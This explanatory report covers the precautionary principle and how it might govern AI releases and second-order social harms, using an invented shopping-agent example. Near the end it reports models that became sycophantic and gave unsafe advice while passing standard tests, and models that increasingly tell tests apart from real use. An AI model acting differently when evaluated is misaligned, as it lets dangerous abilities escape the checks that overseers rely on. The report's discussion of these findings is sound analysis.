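# Precaution in AI deployment: when to use the precautionary principle and how to apply it to indirect social harms

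## What the precautionary principle says and what second-order harms are

The precautionary principle is the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty about a possible serious harm does not justify postponing protection against it. Governments developed the rule to deal with pollution and later extended it to public health and consumer safety. Regulators, companies and campaigners now argue over whether it should also govern the release of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, for which much of the evidence about harm arrives only after millions of people have started using them.

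Some harms from AI are direct, such as when a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice. Second-order harms come from how people, firms and markets respond once a system is in wide use. These are much harder to test for in advance, which makes them natural candidates for precaution but also makes precaution easy to misapply.

The precautionary principle has no agreed text. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* reports at least 19 definitions, so two people can endorse the principle and still disagree about nearly every case.

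### Where the principle came from

The English name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, where *Vorsorge* means roughly foresight, or taking care in advance. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (O'Riordan and Cameron, 1994) traces the principle to a German notion of good household management and stresses that it always implied an active state. Sweden arguably had the principle first, though the German version is the one that spread. According to the OECD, Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 allowed the authorities to restrict or ban an activity because of a mere risk, provided the risk was not too remote.

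In October 1971, Chancellor Willy Brandt sent parliament the West German federal government's environment programme (Bundesregierung, 1971). A law on air pollution and noise, in force from April 1974, made precaution a binding aim. In its report on that law, the government listed precaution among the principles of its environmental policy, along with making polluters pay and cooperating with citizens and other parts of society (Bundesregierung, 1978). The government explained that the state had to protect nature and use it sparingly, as well as ward off imminent dangers and repair damage.

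That explanation leaves out scientific uncertainty, which most people now take to be the whole point. The Bundesregierung (1986) made the idea explicit in its guidelines on pollutants, insisting that gaps in knowledge must not lead the state to give up precaution. The term had already appeared in English in documents from 1982, according to a short history from the University of Oxford.

Ministers from eight countries gave the idea international standing at the second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea, held in London in 1987. They accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". They set a stricter rule for dumping waste at sea. From January 1989, nobody was to dump any material unless there was no practical alternative on land and the competent international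 organisations had seen proof that the material posed no risk to the marine environment. This rule reversed the burden of proof for dumping a decade before the text that made the reversal famous.

Governments agreed to something milder in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). They agreed that states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Each state was to apply this according to its capabilities.

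Six years later the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy organisation, brought 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists to the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The participants, whose statement appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove the damage. They wanted "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public," to carry the burden of proof.

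### Weak, strong and super-strong forms

Principle 15 is the standard example of the weak form of the principle, and the Wingspread Statement is the standard example of the strong form. Some writers add a "super-strong" form, and their usual example comes from a US Senate hearing on human cloning. In *Cloning*, Blackwelder (2002), president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, told senators that where an activity risks significant damage and the science is uncertain, society should prevent it "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

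| | Weak form | Strong form | Super-strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage | Any harm to health or the environment | Significant damage to others or to future generations |
| Costs | Measures must be cost-effective | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent | On the proponent, by implication |
| Standard of proof | Action can come before full certainty of harm | None stated for showing safety | Evidence that the damage will not occur |

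Under Principle 15, a government can't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay, but it could still decline to act for other reasons, such as that every available measure costs too much. The principle also doesn't specify who must prove what, so whoever wants a restriction will usually have to make the case for it, and if they don't, there will be no restriction.

The Wingspread wording puts the burden of proof on the proponent but doesn't set a standard of proof. This matters because showing that a product is probably safe is much easier than showing it beyond reasonable doubt. The participants also may not have meant to ignore costs altogether, since they called for an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action".

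Blackwelder's wording allows no such leeway. Read literally, his sentence requires certainty that no damage will occur, which is a higher standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that courts need to send someone to prison. No amount of testing can provide that certainty for a complicated product, and the familiar objection that the principle forbids everything is strongest against this version. Still, even the strictest wording left Blackwelder a choice of measures. He wanted a ban on cloning to produce children and at least a moratorium on cloning embryos for research.

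### A threat, some evidence and a remedy

Every version of the principle has the same three parts. They are easiest to see in a 2005 definition from a UNESCO commission on the ethics of science, quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle*. The threat is "morally unacceptable harm", the evidence must make that harm "scientifically plausible but uncertain", and the remedy is action "to avoid or diminish" it.

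Most arguments about the precautionary principle are about how to fill in these parts. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), versions of the principle differ mainly on the evidence, meaning how much uncertainty can prompt the authorities to act. They also differ a lot on the remedy. SEHN's *In Defense of the Precautionary Principle*, which advocates the strong form, lists measures ranging from a complete ban to conditional approval with monitoring, and the European Commission has its own criteria for choosing among measures.

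The strength of evidence needed also depends on the action proposed. Thin evidence may be enough to justify watching a product closely but far too little to justify banning it. Anyone who invokes the principle against an AI system should therefore specify the harm, the evidence for it, and exactly what the developer or regulator should do.

The evidence part also separates precaution from ordinary safety work. An insurer that covers a million drivers can predict next year's crashes fairly well. This is risk in the narrow sense, where the outcomes are familiar and the probabilities can be estimated. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, and there may be outcomes that nobody has thought of. Measures against a known risk are called prevention, and measures against an uncertain one are called precaution. The economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich, whom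 the OECD cites, describe prevention as managing a risk and precaution as managing the wait for better information.

The West German government drew much the same line in practice. Under its 1986 guidelines, the duty to avert a *danger* arose only when experience or science made damage sufficiently probable, and a remote possibility was not enough. Precaution applied earlier. The government, quoting a 1985 Federal Administrative Court ruling, extended it to damage that nobody could rule out because current knowledge neither confirmed nor refuted the causal link. The court called this a *Besorgnispotential*, a potential for concern.

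Writers disagree about whether the principle applies only on the uncertain side of this line. The text of Principle 15 covers anything short of full certainty, so a regulator could cite it even for a risk with well-known odds. According to the OECD's summary, the UNESCO commission wanted quantifiable harms handled by ordinary risk management and excluded purely hypothetical or imaginary ones. That leaves precaution for threats that scientific examination has found plausible but that nobody can measure. The narrower reading seems more useful for AI, because it stops people from invoking the principle when a standard test would settle the matter. The European Environment Agency likewise considers precaution particularly relevant where knowledge is small relative to ignorance, and gives emerging technologies as its example.

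### What makes a harm second-order

A second-order harm comes from how people, firms and markets respond to a system's use, rather than directly from any single output. In a hypothetical example, applicants use a tool that writes job applications to send five times as many letters, all of them polished. Employers can no longer tell which candidates are keen, so they stop reading letters and hire through personal contacts. People without contacts then find it harder to get work. As is typical of second-order harms, each letter is harmless and probably helpful, and some of the people who lose out have never used the tool.

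A harm can affect many people without being second-order. If a shopping assistant overcharges a million people by two dollars each, that is a direct harm repeated a million times, and an auditor could find every instance by reading the records. A rough test is whether the harm would show up in the record of one user's session. The overcharge would, but the job-seeker without contacts doesn't appear in anyone's session.

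Manipulation can cause both direct and second-order harms. When a system exploits a user's fears to change their vote or purchase, it harms that person directly. If it does this to enough people, it may decide an election, shift market prices, or lead the public to distrust all advice from machines, including good advice. These second-order harms fall on people the system never addressed. Assessors have to look for both kinds of harm, using different methods, and finding no direct harm is only weak evidence that there are no second-order harms. A nudge too small to worry about in one conversation could still matter in a close election if the system pushes many users the same way.

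The precautionary principle may not cover indirect social harms. The Rio text is about the environment, and Wingspread adds human health. The OECD notes that applying the principle outside environmental policy is contested. There is some precedent for considering indirect harm, though. In 1986 the German federal government was already concerned with indirect and long-term damage from chemicals, including damage that a substance causes only in combination with others or after it has changed into something else. SEHN goes further and wants assessors to count indirect and cumulative harms to social systems as well as ecological ones. Some of the principle's advocates thus already favour extending it to jobs, markets or elections, but this extension is not settled law.

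### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if everyone agreed that the principle applied, there would still be a problem of timing. David Collingridge, a technology-policy researcher at Aston University in England, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980, and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, people and businesses have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

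Railways are a good historical example of second-order effects. In early nineteenth-century England, opponents of the new lines warned of disaster for health and safety, and some used force against the surveyors. They were wrong about the specifics, as the OECD recounts, but railways and the coal economy around them had enormous effects that neither side had predicted. Food supplies and life expectancy improved; the gap in development between regions widened, which helped imperial conquest; and the longer shift to fossil fuels led to global warming. Inspecting a locomotive in 1830 would not have revealed any of these effects, and by the time they were visible, whole economies depended on railways and coal.

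The dilemma is most severe for second-order harms. A developer can catch many direct harms in a laboratory, with a few hundred testers, while the design is still easy to change. A second-order harm doesn't exist until large numbers of people have changed their behaviour, and those changes make the technology hard to withdraw. In the job applications example, the first solid sign of trouble would be that employers had reorganised their hiring, and switching off the tool at that point would not bring the old system back.

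Collingridge's own answer was to take small steps, keep designs flexible and share decisions among many people, rather than to make a blanket demand for proof of safety. People could then learn quickly from mistakes while those mistakes still did little damage. This approach is compatible with the weak form of the principle, which leaves the choice of measure open. It fits badly with the super-strong form, which would stop anyone from taking the first step and learning from it.

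### An invented example: the shopping agent

The rest of this report returns to one example, whose figures are all invented. A company plans to release a personal AI agent that recommends goods, buys them and moves its users' savings between accounts and investments. It expects 10 million users, each making 100 purchases a year through the agent at an average of $40 and letting it manage $5,000 of savings. The agent would make a billion purchases a year, worth $40 billion, and control $50 billion of savings. OpenAI and Meta already had comparable personal agents on the market in late 2026.

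Suppose that in testing the shopping agent orders the wrong item once in every 10,000 purchases. At full scale that means 100,000 mistaken orders a year, worth about $4 million. The harm is direct, the company can estimate it, and refunds would cover most of it, so prevention is the right approach.

The harder cases arise when others react to the agent. Sellers may work out what it prefers and change their products and prices to suit it, which could harm customers who have never installed it. Or the agent may decide to move millions of savers' money out of the same bank in one afternoon, and other depositors may notice the withdrawals. Nobody could reliably estimate the probability of either before release. A trial with 1,000 users would be of limited help because it would involve only $5 million of savings, probably too little for any bank or seller to react to.

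## Deciding whether precaution is the right rule

Nobody can put a reliable probability on the shopping agent setting off a bank run. That alone doesn't justify precaution, because almost every new product has some possible effect whose probability nobody knows. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the total value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Philosophers and legal scholars have tried to work out when a decision-maker should be more cautious than this rule requires.

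### Gardiner's core principle

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is far too cautious as a general rule, although it has the advantage of requiring only a ranking of the outcomes and no probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example with two options and two states of the world. The first option is worth 7 in the first state and 6 in the second, while the second option is worth 15 in the first state and 5 in the second. Maximin selects the first option, because 6 is more than 5, and so gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the first state had a probability of 99%, the expected values would be 6.99 and 14.9, and taking the first option would be absurd.

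The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), kept maximin but limited it to cases that meet four conditions. He took the first three from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and added the fourth:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
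3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. It requires a chooser who, in Rawls's words, "cares very little, if anything," about doing better than the guaranteed amount (quoted in Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*). Gardiner gives the example of a homeowner who buys insurance, paying a modest premium they don't much miss to rule out ruin. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On that reading, a product with large benefits could still meet the condition if the possible harm were terrible enough.

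Gardiner thinks his principle also fits climate change. He argues that people who disagree about climate precautions mostly disagree about whether the principle's conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires almost no sacrifice, nearly every decision rule recommends it. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer maximin to a rival such as minimax regret, which also needs no probabilities, when the precaution requires a larger sacrifice. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that precautionary practices in navigation are too diverse for one principle to capture.

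The philosopher Greg Bognar argued in 2011 that Gardiner's principle is redundant because expected utility gives the same answers if the decision-maker treats all outcomes as equally probable whenever the real probabilities are unknown. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that equal probabilities create only an illusion of control. They also depend on how the assessor lists the outcomes. A bank run gets a probability of one half if the list is "bank run" and "no bank run", but two thirds if the assessor splits "bank run" into two ways a run could start.

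These criticisms seem to weaken Gardiner's principle more as a complete theory of precaution than as a screening test. If rival rules lead to the same decision whenever the four conditions are met, a decision-maker who finds that the conditions are met can act without first settling which rule is correct.

### Irreversible and catastrophic harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, but in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he proposed two narrower versions of it. Under the first, when a catastrophe is possible, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case. The second covers irreversible harm and needs more explanation because "irreversible" is hard to define.

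Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. He identifies two meanings that are more useful. The first comes from economics and concerns flexibility. When regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible loss is, they should be willing to spend money or accept a delay or restriction now to keep the ability to prevent it later. An investor does much the same by buying land that contains gold too expensive to mine, in case mining gets cheaper.

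The second meaning comes from environmental ethics. Some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are distinctive in that no other good can replace what is lost. Sunstein doesn't claim that such things are infinitely valuable, and he thinks this meaning affects how we should think about a loss but doesn't imply any particular policy.

The first meaning is more useful for AI releases. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and the company can't get the copies back. Keeping the weights private for the first few months preserves the option of withdrawing the model.

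Second-order harms can be hard to reverse because, as Collingridge warned, switching a system off may not undo the changes people have made around it. Assessors should therefore ask how long people would need to restore what they had, as well as whether the developer can turn the system off. They should also ask whether the losses from delaying a system can be reversed, since a pupil who would have learned fractions with a tutoring tool this year can't get that year back.

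### Steel's account of proportionality

Steel builds a version of the principle from three parts. The most basic is that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. This is a constraint on decision rules. It excludes any rule that uncertainty can paralyse, but it doesn't pick out a particular measure. A regulator would violate it by refusing to act until a cost-benefit analysis had a numerical probability for every outcome.

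The second part is the familiar combination of a threat, some evidence and a remedy, each of which the decision-maker can adjust to the case. The third is proportionality, which Steel divides into two requirements:

- **Consistency:** the version of the principle that someone uses to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the decision-maker should prefer the less costly.

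Suppose a regulator wants to ban the shopping agent because it could possibly cause a financial crisis. A ban could possibly cause one too, since users might switch to a rival's agent that has fewer safeguards and might move their savings just as abruptly. A rule against anything that could possibly cause a crisis would therefore forbid the ban as well as the agent, so it can't justify the ban.

Suppose the regulator asks for some evidence before acting, and has simulations in which many copies of the agent empty the same bank at once. The regulator proposes a daily limit on how much of its users' savings the agent can move. The limit passes if there is no comparable evidence that it would cause a crisis. A complete ban on moving savings might pass too, but efficiency favours the limit if it gives enough protection and costs users less. Steel adds that nobody should compare costs in a way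 that makes uncertainty a reason for endless delay.

The consistency test works well for exposing self-defeating arguments, but the assessor still has to judge how strong the evidence is on each side, which is usually what people disagree about.

### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein makes the best-known objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), where he rejects the strong form because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. If a regulator blocks the shopping agent, for example, some people who struggle to manage their money will go on missing payments and falling into debt.

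The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Sunstein assumes, without saying so, that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. But most versions of the principle require a severe threat, and in well-documented past cases the two risks were usually unequal.

This answers only part of the objection, because, as Steel points out, a minimum standard of evidence doesn't help when the precaution's own harms also meet it. He rejects two other common replies. The philosopher Per Sandin suggested judging a precaution only against the danger that prompted it, so that giving antibiotics before surgery counts as a precaution against infection even if it breeds resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore resistance when deciding how doctors should prescribe antibiotics. Other writers argue that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than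 doing good. But a regulation is itself an act, so the government also has that stronger duty to avoid the harms the regulation causes.

Steel's own answer is the consistency test, which requires the decision-maker to examine a precaution's risks before recommending it. The test avoids contradictory advice, but if every available precaution fails it, the principle can't justify any of them.

The historical record suggests that not everyone accepts the weak form, contrary to Sunstein's further complaint that everyone already does. The encyclopedia cites cases in which opponents of regulation argued that the lack of conclusive proof was a reason not to act, even though there was some positive evidence of harm.

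### Manson's objection

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson examined a version of the precautionary principle that he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a precaution. He objected that someone can always imagine a catastrophe that the precaution itself would cause. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, compare this objection to a reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. His critics answered that, for all anyone knows, there is a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest.

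The usual reply is to exclude mere possibilities, as Gardiner does by requiring realistic outcomes. David Resnik, a bioethicist, requires threats to be plausible, meaning that scientific arguments support them, such as an analogy with past cases or a good fit with what is already known. A plausible threat can still be very improbable. A bank run set off by the shopping agent is plausible because depositors have often panicked after seeing others withdraw their money, but the idea that the agent will make its users forget how to count is not.

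Turner and Hartzell warn that if the standard of evidence is raised high enough, the principle no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is where it was meant to apply. They conclude that nobody can make the Wingspread wording precise without making it implausible. That would be a serious defect in a mechanical rule, but it matters less for a general principle, which officials have to turn into specific standards for each field.

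### Peterson's impossibility results

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson proved that certain precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other plausible principles of rational choice. He calls an outcome "fatal" if it is worse than some cut-off point, whether or not anyone dies.

Under the precautionary rule in Peterson's first result, we should choose the act that is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, and treat two acts as equally good if they are equally likely to lead to one. Suppose two plans for releasing the shopping agent each have a 2% chance of a fatal outcome. Plan A has a 1.5% chance of bringing down ten banks and a 0.5% chance of bringing down one. For Plan B, these chances are reversed. Under the rule, the plans are equally good. But Peterson also assumes that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely, and on that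 assumption Plan B is better.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proved that these two requirements conflict even without Peterson's other assumptions. But a defender of the rule can easily avoid the conflict by dropping the half about ties, and Stewart concedes that some might.

The second result is harder to escape. Peterson proved that four conditions can't all hold:

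- **Precaution:** prefer the act that is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.
- **Trade-offs** (the Archimedean condition): if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some worthwhile reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
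- **Dominance:** don't prefer one act to another that turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world.
- **Total order:** the decision-maker can compare all the acts, and the preferences don't go round in a circle.

Most of the conflict is between the first two conditions. Anyone who accepts trade-offs will sometimes take a higher chance of catastrophe for a large enough benefit, and the precaution condition forbids this. Peterson gave up precaution as a rule for choosing acts, but he allowed that it might guide beliefs or limit which decision rules people use.

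Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects the trade-off condition instead. He argues that calling an outcome fatal means that ordinary benefits can't compensate for it. He also objects that Peterson's proof needs a list of the possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when nobody can list them. For instance, the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise. Steel objects to the trade-off condition on the narrower ground that, when likelihoods can only be judged roughly, any claim that one change exactly offsets another is arbitrary.

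Stewart answers much of this by deriving the same contradiction from far weaker assumptions. He drops dominance and total order, and allows for likelihoods and values that nobody can compare. He replaces exact compensation with the assumption that, in at least one pair of acts, the act substantially more likely to end in catastrophe is still an acceptable choice. He also doubts that anyone can usefully apply the principle to unknown outcomes without at least a rough, provisional description of them.

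Defenders who keep the precaution condition must therefore say that no such pair exists, and that no benefit, however large, could justify a substantially higher chance of a fatal outcome. This is hard to believe if one bank's failure counts as fatal, and much easier if only something like human extinction does. The results are a good reason to reserve absolute rules for the very worst outcomes. They don't apply to Steel's basic rule about uncertainty, because it doesn't rank acts.

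Stewart suggests a way to use both kinds of reasoning. The decision-maker starts with the range of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out, and keeps only the options that have the highest expected utility at one or more probabilities in that range. From these, the decision-maker chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the range is highest.

Suppose experts can say only that the shopping agent has a 0 to 1% chance of triggering a bank run. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

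| Option | Result without a run | Result with a run | Expected result at 0% | Expected result at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 400 | −99,600 | 400 | −600 |
| Release with a limit on moving savings | 300 | −9,700 | 300 | 200 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release is best if the probability is below about 0.11%, and the limited release is best above that. Not releasing the agent is never best, so the first step eliminates that option. The second step selects the limited release, because its lowest expected result is 200, compared with −600 for full release. Plain maximin would have selected not releasing the agent.

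The answer depends heavily on the range of probabilities. If the experts can't exclude a probability of 5%, the limited release has an expected result of −200 at that probability, and not releasing the agent is the better choice. Paul Bartha and his co-authors put the steps in the opposite order, avoiding catastrophe first and maximising expected utility second. If a bank run counts as a catastrophe, their approach would favour not releasing the agent in both cases.

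### Five screening questions

The conditions that survive these objections can be put to a proposed release as five questions:

1. Is there a specific threat, with a plausible mechanism and some evidence behind it?
2. Are the probabilities too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment?
3. Would the worst realistic outcome be catastrophic, or very slow or impossible to reverse?
4. Is there a measure that would leave an acceptable worst case while giving up relatively little?
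5. Does that measure pass the same test, or does it create a comparable threat of its own?

If the answer to the first question is "no", the analysis stops until someone finds evidence. If the answer to the second is "no", ordinary risk assessment is enough, though it may still lead to strict measures. If the answer to the third is "no", the weak form can still support cheap measures such as monitoring, but there is little reason to base the decision on the worst case. A "no" to the fourth or fifth is a reason to look for a different measure. A case comes close to Gardiner's core principle, where maximin is easiest to defend, only when all five answers are a clear "yes".

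The table applies the questions to four invented deployments. The open-weights example assumes a capable model whose tests suggest it could help people carry out cyberattacks.

| Question | Shopping agent | Open model weights | Hiring filter in one firm | School tutoring tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible threat? | Yes: a bank run, or sellers adapting to the agent | Yes: attackers use the model | Yes: unfair rejections | Yes: pupils rely on it and learn less |
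| Probabilities too uncertain? | Yes | Yes | No: an audit can estimate error rates | Partly: a trial can measure a year's learning but not lasting effects |
| Catastrophic or hard to reverse? | A run could be both; sellers' changes are only slow to reverse | Release is permanent; damage could be very large | Serious for applicants, but the firm can review its decisions | Not catastrophic, but lost learning is hard to make up |
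| Measure at low cost? | Yes for savings: limit transfers | Partly: offer the model through the company's servers first, though researchers lose some access | Yes: audit, with human review | Yes: trial in some schools |
| Measure passes its own test? | Probably | Probably, if delay creates no comparable danger | Yes | Yes, if the trial is short |
| **Result** | Precaution for savings, ordinary testing for purchases | Strong case for precaution before release | Ordinary risk assessment | Trial, then monitoring |

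The result differs between the shopping agent's two functions because they pose different threats. The company could release the agent with a limit on moving savings. That could prevent the worst outcome while losing little of the agent's value to users, since most of that value may lie in the shopping.

The case for precaution with the open weights depends as much on the fact that their release can't be undone as on the size of the threat. It would be much weaker if an equally capable model were already free to download, because withholding this one would then protect hardly anyone.

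The result for the hiring filter depends on only one firm using it. If most employers in a region bought the same filter, the people it wrongly rejected could be shut out of work altogether, and an audit of any single firm might not reveal this. The assessor would then have to start again from the first question.

### How second-order harms fare

Second-order harms usually meet two of the conditions. Estimates of their probability are unreliable because the harms depend on how people will react to a system they haven't used yet. The harms are also slow to reverse, since people and firms have to change their habits back.

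Indirect social harms often fail the other two conditions. A shift in how employers hire or how shops set prices can hurt many people without being catastrophic. And the benefits are rarely trivial, because these harms come from widespread use, and people adopt products they find useful. In the earlier example of the tool that writes job applications, the threat to applicants without contacts is real, but few would call it a catastrophe, and many applicants would miss the tool. Gardiner's principle doesn't apply to that case on either reading of his second condition.

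Sunstein's idea of making sacrifices to preserve flexibility suits the hiring tool better than maximin does. The developer could release the tool in a few regions first, and employers could keep an alternative way to apply. Neither measure requires treating the worst case as a disaster. Maximin is best kept for the smaller number of second-order harms that could spread quickly and do enormous damage, such as a run on several banks.

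### Signs of misuse

The clearest sign of misuse is examining the worst case on only one side. A regulator might describe a bank run in detail and say nothing about what users would do if the agent were unavailable. Sunstein calls this a narrow "viewscreen", and he thinks it explains why the strong form of the principle seems to give guidance. He attributes it to several habits of mind. People feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, so they notice what a new product might take away and overlook what it might provide. They tend to assume that nature is benign, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and focus on how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how unlikely it is. They also neglect what a restriction would do to the rest of the system.

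Interested parties can exploit these habits. In Sunstein's example, European farmers appealed to precaution to hold back American competitors, who were far more likely to grow genetically modified crops. An established bank that demands a ban on the shopping agent may be right about the danger, but the ban would also help it keep deposits that the agent would have moved elsewhere. Officials should ask the bank for the same evidence they would want from anyone else, and ask whether a limit on transfers would meet its concern.

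Developers can also misuse uncertainty to justify a release. A company may say there is no evidence of harm when nobody has looked for any, or treat the lack of proof as a reason to release everything at once. The weak form of the precautionary principle is meant to rule out that argument. A developer who cites the patients or pupils a delay would hurt should also have to explain why a limited release couldn't help most of them.

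## The arguments over precaution in AI policy and the record of past precaution

Critics of precaution in AI policy usually make practical objections rather than philosophical ones. They say restrictions deprive people of useful products, respond to harms nobody has seen, protect established firms from competition and let less careful rivals get ahead. Supporters answer that waiting for proof has gone badly wrong before. Both sides appeal to history, and a few researchers have tried to work out how often past precautions were needless and what was lost by taking them.

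### The innovation principle

In the 2010s the American technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation". He argued that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies, and that governments should usually deal with problems as they arise. The philosopher Max More had earlier proposed a similar "proactionary principle". More considers the freedom to innovate highly valuable, and wants anyone proposing a restriction to count the opportunities people would lose as well as the direct costs.

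In debates about AI, the usual rival to the precautionary principle is the innovation principle. Castro and McLaughlin (2019) set it out in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. They argue that most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and add guardrails only where necessary.

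This can be read in two ways. On a weak reading, regulators must consider a rule's effect on innovation before adopting it. On a strong reading, people may use a new technology until someone shows that it does harm. Castro and McLaughlin's text supports both. They accept regulation where markets, courts and existing laws are unlikely to be enough and the possible harm is more than minor, which is close to the weak form of the precautionary principle. But they also tell policymakers to wait and craft solutions to specific problems "if they occur", which fits the strong reading.

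Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, asks whether the two principles give wholly contradictory guidance. Their weak forms need not conflict, because a regulator can refuse to treat uncertainty as an excuse for delaying protective measures and still consider how each measure would burden innovators. The strong forms conflict because each puts the burden of proof on the other side.

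Castro and McLaughlin define the precautionary principle in its strong form, so some of their criticism does not apply to the version governments agreed to in Rio. They also concede that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, where a mistake could be catastrophic. In the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir complain that some policymakers in the US and UK go further and present precaution as hostility to technology.

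### Forgone benefits

Castro and McLaughlin mainly object that precaution causes harm of its own. One of their examples is genetically modified crops, which some countries banned even though scientists almost unanimously consider them safe. They argue that such bans can raise food prices and, because other crops yield less, lead farmers to clear more forest. They also cite research suggesting that the crops could have prevented thousands of deaths from malnutrition in African countries that delayed approving them.

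The strength of this objection depends on the measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shopping agent would be worth $400 million a year to its users, or $300 million with a limit on how much of their savings it can move. Delaying the product for six months would cost users $200 million. Releasing it immediately, with the limit in place for those six months, would cost them $50 million. Making the company report its daily transfers to a bank regulator might cost $1 million. Even if the forgone benefits are reason enough to reject the first measure, they may be a weak argument against the other two. ITIF itself recommends pilot programmes, which are hard to distinguish from a cautious release.

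People also see some costs more easily than others. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case studies, points out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and clearly allocated, whereas the costs of failing to act are vaguer, later and more widely spread. This is a good reason to distrust a simple tally of compliance costs. But when regulators keep a product off the market, the losses are also hard to see, because nobody can identify the people it would have helped.

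### Speculative harms and the evidence dilemma

Another common objection is that AI regulation responds to harms that haven't happened. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples of this objection. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on advanced AI models in 2024, he insisted that regulation rest on empirical evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI aren't meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them.

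The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

The speed of AI progress makes the dilemma worse because major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. By the end of that year, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

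Testing before release doesn't catch every risk. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability.

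Bengio and colleagues don't recommend any policy, and the evidence dilemma doesn't settle the matter in favour of precaution, because the dilemma also includes the risk of acting too early. Still, some developers have taken precautions without proof of danger. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is an example of the weak form of the principle, since the companies acted without waiting for certainty but still released the models.

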